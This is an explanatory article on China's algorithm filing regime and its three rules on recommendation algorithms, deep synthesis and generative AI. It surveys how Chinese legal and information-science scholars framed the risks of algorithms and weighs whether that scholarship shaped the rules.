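# How Chinese legal scholarship shaped algorithm filing and generative AI rules

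## What are China's three algorithm rules, and what is algorithm filing?

Algorithm filing (算法备案) is a Chinese regulatory procedure that requires a company to give the state a description of the algorithm behind any recommendation feed, face-swap tool or chatbot that could sway public opinion. The company receives a number, which it must display to users. China issued three sets of binding rules on algorithms between 2021 and 2023. The first, on recommendation algorithms, created the filing procedure. The second extended it to AI-made or AI-altered media, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis", and the third to generative AI services. While officials worked on these rules, Chinese law professors and information scientists were publishing articles on the dangers of algorithms, often in the same vocabulary.

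### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) regulates online content and drafted all three rules. It is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the CAC as the clear leader in Chinese AI governance and online content control as its core competence. This focus on content helps to explain why the filing duty covers only services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that can shape public opinion or move people to act. Even a sophisticated algorithm falls outside the duty if it can do neither.

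The three rules rank fairly low in Chinese law. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. Below these are administrative regulations, which the State Council (the central government's cabinet) issues, and then departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and commissions issue alone or jointly. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in an English-language legal database, classifies the first algorithm rule as a departmental rule, and the other two are departmental rules as well.

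Courts must apply laws and administrative regulations, but they only consult departmental rules. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry may not use a departmental rule to cut citizens' rights or add to their duties unless a law or a State Council regulation gives it a basis. This is why Article 1 of each algorithm rule lists the laws and regulations it rests on. All three lists include the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The first two rules also rest on the State Council's Measures on Internet Information Services, which date from 2000 and are under revision. A second round of public comment opened in July 2026, according to 中新网's *《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), a report by the state-run China News Service.

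Penalties are modest. Where no higher law sets a punishment, a provider that fails to file its recommendation algorithm faces a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, a small sum for a large platform. 汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a clause-by-clause comparison by the Beijing law firm Han Kun, shows that the CAC included the same range of fines in its draft on generative AI and then removed it. The final text keeps the power to suspend the service.

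### What the three rules cover

Chinese law defines recommendation algorithms more broadly than everyday speech, where the term means software that picks what a person sees next, such as the next clip on a short-video app. Article 2 of 国家网信办's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the algorithm recommendation provisions, lists five kinds of technique for supplying information to users: generating or synthesising content, pushing personalised items, ranking and selecting, filtering search results, and dispatching and decision-making. The last item extends a rule that began with news feeds to the software that assigns orders to food couriers.

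Deep synthesis means making or altering media by algorithm, as when a phone app puts the user's face on a film actor's body. Article 23 of 国家网信办's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the deep synthesis rules, covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and its examples include face replacement, music generation and question-and-answer dialogue. Article 22 of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the generative AI measures, defines generative AI as models and related techniques that can generate text, images, audio, video and similar content. A chatbot that drafts a letter of complaint is one example.

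These categories overlap heavily. Generating content is the first technique on the 2021 list, and question-and-answer dialogue is a form of deep synthesis, so a public chatbot can fall under all three rules. Sheehan remarked that the CAC's draft on generative AI covered almost exactly the same things as the deep synthesis rules, with more emphasis on text and training data. The ministries had signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, just five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

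| | Algorithm recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis rules | Generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Final text signed | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Signatories | CAC; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology; State Administration for Market Regulation | CAC; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |
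| Scope | Anyone in China who uses the listed techniques to provide internet information services (Art. 2) | Providers, their technical supporters and users (Art. 23); app stores must check deep synthesis apps (Art. 13) | Anyone who offers generated content to the public in China, including through a programming interface (Arts. 2, 22) |
| Main duties | Promote "mainstream" values (Arts. 6, 11); explain the service's basic workings and offer an off switch (Arts. 16–17); protect minors, older people, workers and consumers (Arts. 18–21) | Verify users' identities (Art. 9); review inputs and outputs (Art. 10); mark all generated content, and label it conspicuously where it could mislead the public (Arts. 16–17) | Prevent illegal content and discrimination (Art. 4); train on lawfully sourced data (Art. 7); protect users' inputs (Art. 11); label images and video (Art. 12); stop illegal output,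 correct the model and report (Art. 14) |
| Filing duty | Providers that meet the public-opinion test (Art. 24) | The same, plus technical supporters (Art. 19) | The same test; security assessment and algorithm filing (Art. 17) |

Sources sometimes give different dates for the same rule because the agencies published the texts some days after signing them. They signed the algorithm recommendation provisions on 31 December 2021 and published them on 4 January 2022. They signed the generative AI measures on 10 July 2023 and published them on 13 July.

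The CAC issued each draft alone, and other ministries joined only at the end. The first rule's draft was open for comment from 27 August to 26 September 2021, according to *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy. Graham Webster listed the changes between that draft and the final text for Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), and the first item on his list was "More bureaucracies at the table".

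The rules also differ in how far they reach into a company. The generative AI measures exempt firms, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The CAC added this exemption after the comment period, and *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) credits it with relieving model developers of much of the compliance burden. Under Article 2, where the state has separate provisions on using generative AI for news publishing, film production or literary creation, those provisions apply. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a lawyers' overview of Chinese AI regulation, reads this too broadly and treats all three activities as outside the measures.

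All three rules remain in force, and regulators have since built on them. The same overview lists separate measures on labelling AI-generated content (in force since September 2025), ethics review (from March 2026) and human-like companion services (from July 2026). Under the ethics measures, a company whose high-risk system has already gone through filing or registration that included an ethics review does not have to repeat the expert check the measures would otherwise require.

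### Filing, registration and licence

Filing (beian, 备案) means placing required information on record with an authority. An algorithm's provider submits this information within ten working days of launching the service. Under Article 25 of the algorithm recommendation provisions, the authority must accept the filing within thirty working days if the documents are complete.

Registration (dengji, 登记) is a lighter procedure for an application that calls a generative model someone else has already filed. Local cyberspace offices handle registration, while the national CAC handles the filing of the underlying services.

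A licence (xuke, 许可) is permission that a business must obtain before starting an activity. For instance, a recommendation service that carries internet news needs a news licence under Article 13, regardless of what it has filed.

The distinction between filing and licensing matters because the three texts are departmental rules, and China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let a ministry create a new licence by departmental rule. The CAC would have exceeded its powers if it had required a licence for algorithms in any of the three. A filing requirement is within its powers as long as the authority only checks that the papers are complete and records them.

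Algorithm filing and generative AI service filing are separate procedures with separate public lists, and a chatbot company may have to complete both. English-language accounts often treat them as one, which is understandable because Article 17 of the generative AI measures refers only to a security assessment and algorithm filing, and the term "generative AI service filing" appears nowhere in the text. The CAC nonetheless runs such a filing in the name of the measures, with testing before release, and publishes the results. According to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed this filing by 31 October 2026, and 955 applications had completed registration. Neither total includes algorithm filings.

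On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings and closed the old algorithm filing system (国家网信办, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026). Older guides to the algorithm registry (the CAC's system for receiving algorithm filings and the lists it publishes from them) therefore direct readers to a site no longer in use.

### Core journals, information science and the professors who advise ministries

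Much of the Chinese writing on algorithms appeared in core journals (核心期刊), which are journals listed in a selective index. The two best-known indexes for the humanities and social sciences are a guide that Peking University Library has compiled since the 1990s and the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, which Nanjing University runs. Universities count articles in these journals when they hire and promote, so legal scholars who write about algorithms have good reason to publish there. Core status is a sign of academic standing, but it is little indication of whether officials read an article.

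Information science (情报学) in China has no exact Western counterpart. The word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence". The field grew out of the state institutes that, from the 1950s, collected and digested foreign scientific literature for planners and engineers, and Chinese universities still group it with library and archive studies. Its researchers study how people search for, share and use information, as well as retrieval systems, data management and the monitoring of online opinion, so recommendation feeds were a natural subject for them. They used surveys and models of user behaviour and had long written for government clients, while the law journals focused on rights, duties and liability.

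Law professors in China often advise ministries as well as write about them. Ministries draft their own rules, often in areas where no statute yet settles the details, and State Council regulations let them bring in outside experts or commission a university to write a draft. Leading universities are public, and many reward advisory work alongside publication. Sheehan names several think tanks and scholars whose work contributes to AI rule-making, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

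This closeness makes influence plausible but hard to establish. *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, a Chinese commentary on the first rule published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists black boxes, algorithmic discrimination and information cocoons among the problems that needed regulation. An information cocoon forms when a system keeps showing people what they already like, which narrows what they see. The terms are common in the journals, but the commentary came after the rule, and regulators could have taken the terms from scholars, scholars from regulators, or both from the press. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the first two rules to mid-level officials, academics, journalists, technologists and policy researchers at technology companies. For example, the protection for couriers followed a viral magazine article that drew on labour sociologists' work.

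Did scholarship shape the text of these rules, and if so, which clauses? Does the resulting registry work as oversight, meaning that officials or the public learn something from a filing that lets them change what an algorithm does?

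## How did Chinese law journals describe the risks of algorithms?

Chinese legal scholars began to study algorithms as a subject in their own right in about 2018, three years before the CAC published its first draft rule. They variously described the danger as a new kind of power, opacity, unfair treatment of customers, a narrowing of what people read, and punishment without a hearing. The choice of description mattered because it shaped which branch of law a scholar used. Scholars who think that a platform governs people turn to constitutional and administrative law, while those who think that it merely sells them a service turn to contract and tort.

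### Algorithmic power

The Chinese words for power (权力) and a right (权利) are both pronounced *quanli*, and legal writers often contrast the state's power with the citizen's rights. Under the idea of algorithmic power (算法权力), private companies hold power too, because whoever controls an algorithm can steer other people's choices and incomes. Ma Changshan (2018) wrote early on, in *智能互联网时代的法律变革*, published in the law journal 法学研究, that the intelligent internet had structurally changed the relation between power and rights.

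Liu Quan (2020), in *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, calls an online marketplace's power to write and enforce rules for its sellers a typical private power. This power is useful because the state cannot police every online shop, but platforms can abuse it, and Liu doubts that competition and contract law are enough to prevent that. Liu would therefore apply some principles of public law to companies. Platforms would have to meet basic standards of fair procedure and fair substance when they make and apply rules, courts would review abuses, and lawmakers would match a platform's liability to its power and profit.

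Zhang Linghan's 2019 article on the rise, "alienation" and regulation of algorithmic power (算法权力的兴起、异化及法律规制) is a standard reference on the subject. Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, credit Zhang and Zheng Ge with calling for new rights to protect people from intelligent algorithms. Hao Zhibin (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, draws on Zhang's point that government and corporate algorithmic power have become entangled.

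Hao describes a disagreement over whether an algorithm can be a form of power. Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun argued in 2021 that it is one, Yu Miao equated algorithmic power with the power of platforms, and Dou Xiaodong and Ouyang Enqian objected that people always do the coercing. Their objection matters in practice because a company could excuse a decision by blaming "the algorithm". Qiu Yaokun's *法社会学视角下的算法规避及其规制* (2023) qualified the idea of algorithmic power by pointing out that users can avoid an algorithm, adjust their behaviour to satisfy it, or feed it confusing signals. Most people do none of this, so Qiu thinks the power works on the whole and that a little evasion is a useful check on it.

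Lv (2023), in *Bibliometric Analysis of Algorithmic Power in China Based on CiteSpace*, searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, for articles with "algorithm" and "power" in the title. The search covered journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index from 1 January 2000 to 24 April 2022 and yielded 1,084 articles after a manual check. Lv used CiteSpace, a program that maps which keywords occur together, and combined its clusters with personal judgement to name three main topics: what algorithmic power is, what risks it carries, and how the law should regulate it. The clusters had a modularity score of 0.64, where anything above 0.3 counts as good, but this means only that the keywords fall into distinct groups. Lv also found no core group of prolific authors and little cooperation between institutions.

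Lv's count of 1,084 articles most likely includes many that have little to do with the legal concept of algorithmic power. Sun and Xiao count just over 50 articles on "algorithmic power" in the same database since 2018, and they mention no restriction to core journals. Lv gives the search terms only in English, so a reader cannot tell which Chinese words they stand for. The works Lv discusses come from media studies, political science and public administration as well as law. The search also runs almost eight weeks past the day the algorithm recommendation provisions took effect. The count is therefore evidence that Chinese social scientists cared about algorithms and power, but it does not show how many legal articles officials could have read while drafting the provisions.

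### The black box

"Algorithmic black box" (算法黑箱) is the usual Chinese term for a system whose workings are hidden from the people it affects. Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, studied the problem using the example of robo-advisers, software that gives customers investment advice.

In *算法“黑箱”的成因、风险及其治理*, the public administration scholars Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun (2020) distinguish three degrees of opacity, based on how much is hidden and from whom. In the mildest, people choose the data and the goal, and only the steps in between are hidden. In the middle one, the company understands its system, the government agency that uses it knows only the goal or the result, and the public knows almost nothing. In the most extreme, no human can follow how the machine reaches its output.

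Tan and Fan match these degrees to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised machine learning. This is a mistake, because a large neural network trained on labelled examples can be as opaque as any other. Their middle case still holds, since it depends more on contracts and secrecy than on mathematics. They explain that companies fear lawsuits if they reveal how they collect data or where their programs fail, and that existing policy papers called for supervision of algorithms without specifying what a company must disclose. The agency then depends on its contractor, cannot find the fault when something goes wrong, and loses the public's trust.

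In *算法悖论与制度因应*, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) surveyed Chinese users about the algorithms companies apply to them. Hao, citing their 6,941 questionnaires, reports that 56 per cent had little or no idea how companies used algorithms and 65 per cent did not understand for what purposes. Xu Ke and Cheng concluded that policy should move from transparency towards "algorithm literacy". This is a different problem from the one Xu Feng described, because a user who has never heard of a ranking algorithm gains nothing from seeing its documentation.

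### Unequal prices and the information cocoon

大数据杀熟, literally "big data killing the familiar", is a form of discrimination in which sellers charge regular customers more than new ones. A seller who knows what people have bought, what they do for a living and how they pay can estimate the highest price each will accept. *大数据杀熟定价算法的法律规制*, an article in Beihang University's social-science journal, attributes the practice to the digital divide, the opacity of algorithms and the abuse of algorithmic power. It proposes a committee to review algorithms and rules on liability for the harm they do. The harms it lists include infringement of customers' equal rights, which describes the practice well, and price collusion, which fits less well because collusion involves several sellers and a single shop can overcharge its regular customers.

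In *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, first published in Chinese in 2020, Ding (2022) doubted that anti-discrimination rules could solve the wider problem. Ding argued that people also discriminate without machines, that no algorithm can be perfectly neutral about the status of the people it sorts, and that social equality is hard to achieve by regulating software.

The information cocoon has the least developed legal argument behind it. Sun and Xiao list black boxes, discrimination, invasion of privacy and procedural justice as the topics that legal articles on algorithmic power generally discuss, but not the cocoon. Lv's list of problems, which draws on all the social sciences, does include it. Lawyers have difficulty with the cocoon because a reader in one has usually clicked on everything willingly and cannot point to a single decision that caused the harm.

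The argument that it is a public problem came more from scholars of administration. In *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024) place it beside discrimination and price discrimination among the most prominent risks of recommendation algorithms, and worry about the effect of these risks on online content as a whole. They tracked what platforms recommended, from the user's side, and found measurable differences in the results. A regulator could therefore test recommendation systems on a large scale without opening them.

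### Decisions without a hearing

Chinese law gives a person who faces an administrative penalty the right to know the grounds, to respond to them and, in some cases, to have a hearing. A system that records an offence and issues the penalty at once gives the person no chance to use these rights beforehand. Hao collects cases in which that chance would have helped. Authorities in one place cancelled more than 1,000 traffic violations that a flaw in their cameras had produced. During the Covid pandemic, a location error turned a person's health code red. The code stayed red after staff had corrected the error, and the person went into quarantine. Explaining a decision afterwards does not always help either. Hao notes that China has almost 70 million drivers aged 51 to 60 and expects most of them to struggle to understand how an automated system reached its decision.

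Liu Xing (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, accepts that software makes officials' decisions more consistent, but argues that officials come to rely on it and stop looking at the individual case. Liu Xing proposes that statutes should specify where such systems may be used, and that "technological due process" should be required in dealings with the people affected.

Chen Jinghui took the argument further in 2020, reasoning that if algorithmic power is as important as people say, an algorithm is a matter of due process and no longer just a company's speech or trade secret. On this view, lawyers do better to apply due process standards to an algorithm than to try to open the black box. This is attractive because judges know how to ask whether someone received notice and a chance to reply, and they don't need to understand engineering to do it. Sun and Xiao object that this approach leaves out the question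 of whether to use an algorithm at all. Even if automatic surveillance is accurate and its procedures are fair, someone still has to decide which places the state should watch.

### What the authors wanted done

Most authors asked for some transparency, but rarely for the publication of source code. Xu Feng took the moderate position that algorithms should generally stay secret, with disclosure as the exception, and that people need a short description of an algorithm's assumptions and limits, its logic, type and function, its designer, its risks, and any major change to it. Where even this is too much to ask, Xu Feng would accept substitutes such as filing with an authority or a right to an explanation. Tan and Fan adopted much the same list in 2020 under the name "meaningful transparency", and added that companies should be able to claim limited exemptions for business secrets.

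Scholars also called for individual rights, and the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains several. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent. A person may demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects their interests, and may refuse it if it was made by automation alone. Hao shows that this right of refusal is hard to apply to traffic fines. A fine may be unlawful if the driver cannot refuse the automated decision, but if the driver refuses and an officer reaches a different result, the state may have breached the rule against punishing the same act twice. Ding worried more generally that individuals find data rights hard to use, and that systems that depend on large amounts of data will work badly if lawmakers grant too many such rights.

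Impact assessment makes the organisation, rather than the individual, responsible for examining a system's risks before using it. Article 55 of the same law requires this assessment from anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions. Hao suggests that companies could also rely on this duty to check what the government does with data, since they supply the systems and hold much of the data. This is optimistic, because few contractors will want to report on the government when it is their best customer.

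Platform accountability covers what happens after harm occurs. It includes Liu Quan's proposal to let courts review platform rules and Chen Canqi's call, in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制* (2023), for special duties on "gatekeeper" platforms and stricter antitrust enforcement. *算法规制的私法进路* (2021), from Shanghai University's social-science journal, reached a similar end through private law. It treats an algorithm as a tool whose controller is responsible for it, and the relationship between controller and user as a trust, so the controller owes the user diligence, loyalty and disclosure.

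Some scholars thought these remedies were misguided. Wang Defu (2021), in *论人工智能算法的法律属性与治理进路*, argued that an AI algorithm is primarily a technical solution, so intellectual property law can settle who profits from it. For public supervision, Wang wanted understandable algorithms, trustworthy data and explainable parameters. Ding blamed the failures on lawyers' habit of writing one rule for every use, and argued for different rules for different scenarios, since a disclosure duty that makes sense in one setting may be harmful in another. A Chinese article translated by CSIS similarly matches the kind of regulation to the type and severity of the harm.

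### Does disclosing an algorithm help anyone?

Shen Weiwei (2019) made the sharpest attack on transparency in *算法透明原则的迷思* (roughly, "The myth of the principle of algorithmic transparency"). Shen complained that Chinese scholars were already treating transparency as the first principle of regulation although hardly anyone writing in Chinese had examined it. Shen defined it narrowly, as a duty to disclose source code, input data and output before any harm occurs, and argued that this duty is usually neither feasible nor necessary.

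Shen questions whether transparency is feasible, because disclosure can help people evade or manipulate an algorithm. A terrorist who knew how an airport's algorithm picks passengers for extra checks could plan around it. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, but spam sites used them to climb the results, so Google made the system secret again. Published data may also expose customers' private details or a firm's trade secrets. Shen accepts transparency for voting machines, because knowing the code gives a voter no way to cheat.

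On necessity, Shen argues that disclosing an algorithm does not mean people will understand it. Judges and ordinary users cannot read code. Engineers can, but the modules of a large system interact unpredictably, and a system that keeps learning will have changed by the time anyone studies the published version. A company can also hide important facts among many irrelevant ones. People can miss faults even in an algorithm they can read. Heartbleed, a security hole in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years although the code was public. A person whom the system has singled out still cannot know whether officials applied the published rule.

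Shen would focus on accountability after the fact, because an algorithm's consequences are easier to establish than its inner workings. The model is American copyright law on file-sharing software, where courts came to care less about how the software worked than about whether its makers had contributed to infringement. Shen also cites the seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery, the American professional body, published in 2017. By Shen's reading, only one and part of another concern disclosure in advance, while the rest deal with redress, audit, explanation and testing.

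Shen makes a strong case against publishing source code to the whole world, but the argument proves less than Shen claims. Shen uses the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of a risk-scoring program, to argue that a defendant would remain suspicious however open the program was. But Loomis complained that the program's maker kept its method secret, so he could not check it. Shen also prefers accountability afterwards for accidents in automated flight, although aviation authorities inspect software before passengers board. Accountability requires evidence, and under one of the seven principles organisations should keep records of their models, data and decisions for later audit, a duty that begins before any harm occurs.

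The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Shen criticizes the release of code and data, while Xu Feng, in the same year, asked for a description in plain words. Most of Shen's examples also assume disclosure to the public. Giving a regulator the same information in confidence does not help spammers or terrorists, and the regulator can hire engineers to read it. Shen mentions restricted disclosure only briefly, saying that it eases the conflicts without removing them. The objections about complexity and constant change apply to a regulator too, and they give reason to doubt that a written description can reveal how a modern system behaves.

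Others defended transparency on grounds that Shen had not considered. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, noted that scholars had never agreed on the subject and argued that transparency has value beyond improving or justifying an algorithm. It supports communication and trust and lets people oversee algorithmic power, which protects their freedom and dignity. An also thought that advances in explainable AI, the techniques for making a model's output intelligible, had weakened the claim that algorithms cannot be understood. An's approach would replace a single duty with layers of rules, from soft to strict. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024), in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究*, also settled for limited transparency, backed by filing and by liability for improper disclosure.

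### What came from Europe and America

Much of the vocabulary came from abroad. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "information cocoon". "The black box society" is the title of a 2015 book by Frank Pasquale, which Shen discusses at length, and "technological due process" comes from a 2008 article by Danielle Citron. Shen also co-translated Lawrence Lessig's *Code 2.0* and "Accountable Algorithms", an American article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues. Shen's point about doubting whether officials applied the published rule comes from that article. Every court case that Shen discusses is American, and Ding had also used an American affirmative-action case to discuss discrimination in 2017.

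Chinese law reviews also published surveys of foreign law. Karman Lucero's *美国算法治理政策与实施进路* described American policy in 环球法律评论, which also published Shen's article. In the same journal, Zuo Yilu's *算法与言论* (2018) explained that American regulators had made so little progress because companies claimed that the output of their algorithms was protected speech, and the courts agreed. Chinese platforms have no comparable defence against the state, so Chinese scholars could adopt the American diagnosis without the obstacle that had blocked many American remedies.

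Individual rights had a European model. The EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions based solely on automation, and Tan and Fan cite its recital on the right to an explanation. A right against automated decisions in a Chinese text may therefore come directly from the GDPR rather than from a Chinese journal article.

### After 2023: digital power and trust

The power framing has since broadened. Sun and Xiao want legal scholars to speak of "digital power" instead, because control over data and computing matters as much as the algorithm, and because governments hold such power as well as companies. Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026), in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性*, place digital power in a "third realm" that is neither public nor private. The older remedies have also become more specific. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作*, would give people a different right to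 an explanation depending on whether the setting is public, private or mixed. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, wants government systems to build in a step at which the person concerned can be heard.

Trust has also become a theme. Zhang Xin used the word in the title of a 2019 article that weighed individual rights against supervision by expert agencies, and Yuan Kang and Ding followed in 2021 and 2022. Huang Weiwen (2025), in *算法信任的法律性质*, asks what the law protects when it protects trust in an algorithm. Huang argues that it cannot be a feeling, since a company can produce that feeling by deceit. Good performance is not enough either, because people may distrust a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver. Sound regulation supports trust but is not the same thing.

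Huang's own answer centers on the relationship between provider and user. In the legal sense, a user trusts an algorithm to do something when there is good reason to believe that it can do the task, will do it for the user's purpose, and has responded properly to the user on both points. An algorithm has no purposes of its own in the ordinary sense, and Huang concedes that with present technology the trust is in the combined system of people and machine.

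Under Huang's argument, providers should give users a simple way to check the system themselves. Where that is too difficult or costly, they should open the system to experts, public audits and government supervision. This partly settles the dispute between Shen and the advocates of transparency, because it fits the form of disclosure to the person who has to use it. Huang is also warier of the state than the earlier writers on platform power, warning that the power to supervise algorithms can expand and be abused like any other, and that more and stricter rules do not necessarily produce more trust.

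## What did information-science journals say about the same risks?

Information scientists took up the risks of algorithms slightly later than legal scholars and borrowed many of their terms. Legal scholars wrote about shoppers, sellers and drivers whose rights a platform or an agency had infringed, while information scientists usually asked whether the information an algorithm passes on is complete and true, who relies on it, and what happens to national security if it is wrong. They discussed algorithmic power, the legal scholars' central idea, mainly as something that opacity makes possible.

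An early example is *Algorithmic Risks and Their Regulation in Intelligent Intelligence Analysis* (2021), by Zhang Tao and Ma Haiqun, two information scientists at Heilongjiang University in Harbin. The paper covers the use of AI to collect and interpret data for decision-makers in fields such as counter-terrorism, finance, military affairs and emergency response. According to the journal's page, *Library and Information Service* (图书情报工作) received it on 22 November 2020 and put it online on 3 July 2021, eight weeks before the CAC released its first draft rule. The National Social Science Fund funded the work under a project on China's intelligence system and the "holistic" view of national security, Xi Jinping's doctrine that security covers the economy, culture and technology as well as defence.

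Zhang Tao and Ma admitted that their own field, information science, had paid little attention to the dangers of algorithms, which scholars of law and public administration had already discussed. They cited Xu Feng's article on the black box, among others, and reused its example of robo-advisers. Ideas on this subject had therefore moved from law journals to information science before either field's work could have reached the regulator.

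### Black boxes, defects and the "intelligence cocoon"

Zhang Tao and Ma trace the black box to two causes. The layers of a neural network are hard for even an analyst to follow, and companies hide their methods from competitors. Zhang and Ma also warn that publishing an algorithm used in intelligence work could give away the intelligence itself, a risk the lawyers had not stressed. With Jiang Lei, they later looked for a technical remedy for the black box in *基于梯度显著度的情报分析BERT算法可视化解释研究* (2025), which applies gradient saliency to the language model BERT to estimate how strongly each word of the input affects the output.

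They define algorithmic defects as faults in the algorithm itself, including bias. A programmer may introduce these without noticing, by training on past decisions that were already unfair. A developer may also build them in deliberately for political or commercial gain. Their main example is again the Loomis case. They wrongly say that the programmers of COMPAS, the risk-scoring program used in that case, included race as a factor, but its questionnaire does not ask about race.

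The "intelligence cocoon" (情报茧房) is their own variation on the information cocoon. A recommendation system learns what an intelligence analyst usually reads and supplies more of it, so the analyst gradually comes to depend on one source. If that source is defective, each report based on it strengthens the analyst's preference for it, and existing assumptions harden. The analysis becomes biased, and the officials who receive it find it harder to agree on a decision.

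This version avoids the lawyers' difficulty of finding anyone with a complaint, because the state is injured when it acts on a bad report. But Zhang Tao and Ma give no example of an analyst to whom this happened. They derive the process from Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a general theory of motivation, so the cocoon remains a hypothesis about how analysts might behave.

The last risk Zhang Tao and Ma describe is manipulation. People can use algorithms to manipulate others, as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried to do with targeted political advertising. Zhang Tao and Ma say the firm directly influenced the American election and the Brexit vote, although nobody has shown that its advertisements changed either result. Algorithms can also manipulate people, which they consider worse because the victims do not notice. They connect the risks in a chain that endangers the person making the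 decision. A black box conceals a defect, the defect puts the analyst in a cocoon, and the algorithm ends up steering the decision.

### Regulation before, during and after use

Zhang Tao and Ma wanted regulation at three stages. Before use, agencies would assess each algorithm by field and security level, and keep a library of approved algorithms so they could replace needlessly complex algorithms with simpler ones. During use, authorities would keep an inventory of automated systems and could investigate them. Because most of these algorithms are confidential, their owners would file the algorithm or its logic with a regulator or industry body. After something went wrong, agencies would assign responsibility according to the type of risk and audit the system. The two scholars also suggested that the state consider an Algorithm Law.

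Much of this has a counterpart in the later rules:

| Stage | Zhang Tao and Ma, for intelligence work | Algorithm recommendation provisions | Generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess algorithms by field and security level | Security assessment for services that can sway opinion (Art. 27) | Security assessment under the same test (Art. 17) |
| During use | Inventory of systems; filing; power to investigate | Regular review by the provider (Art. 8); grading of providers (Art. 23); filing within ten working days of launch (Art. 24); inspections (Art. 28) | Stop illegal output and correct the model (Art. 14); inspections (Art. 19) |
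| After harm | Graded responsibility; audits; a possible Algorithm Law | Warnings, suspension and fines (Art. 31) | Penalties under existing laws; suspension (Art. 21) |

The resemblance, which extends to filing and to grading by risk, is poor evidence of influence because the three stages are common in Chinese administration. In 2019, for instance, the State Council issued a general opinion on supervision "during and after" the event, which applied to businesses of every kind. Whoever drafts it, almost any rule about a risky product will contain a check at the start, some inspection and a penalty.

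The scholars and the regulator could also have drawn on the same material. Zhang Tao and Ma took their assessment stage from a 2018 specification for testing deep-learning algorithms that the China Electronics Standardization Institute compiled with industry and universities. For accountability, they drew on European, American and German proposals from 2019. They note that the CAC had been stressing the supervision of algorithms since 2018, so the regulator may have influenced them. Xu Feng had already accepted filing as a substitute for disclosure in 2019, before they called for it.

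The purpose of filing also differs. Zhang Tao and Ma proposed it for secret systems that serve the state, while the CAC requires it of services offered to the public. Eight weeks is also very little time for a journal article to influence a draft that several offices must clear, unless officials had seen the manuscript earlier.

A later study by Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, gives another reason for doubt. They analysed Chinese policy documents, laws and standards on AI from 2017 to 2024 and found that policy focused on the early stage of governance, with less attention to the middle and late stages. They recommended building a complete chain of prevention, control and safeguards. If regulators were following a three-stage model from the journals, they applied it unevenly.

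### How Chinese and foreign research differed

Zhang Tao returned to the subject with his student Wang Zheng and compared what Chinese and foreign researchers had written about governing algorithms. They used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each group as a topic. The researchers then name the topics themselves. The variety Zhang and Wang used, LDA, is the most common algorithm in intelligence analysis, according to *数智时代情报分析中算法分类、演进及应用研究* (2025), a review of ten years of articles in five core journals.

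For *国内外算法治理研究的主题比较与发展趋势* (2024), Zhang Tao and Wang searched core journals in CNKI and the Web of Science, an international index, for "algorithmic governance", "algorithmic regulation" and "algorithmic power", with no date limit. After removing irrelevant results, they had 415 Chinese and 358 English articles. They counted English articles by Chinese scholars in foreign journals as foreign. They then ran a topic model on the titles, abstracts and keywords, and chose nine topics for each group using "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts the words in a text.

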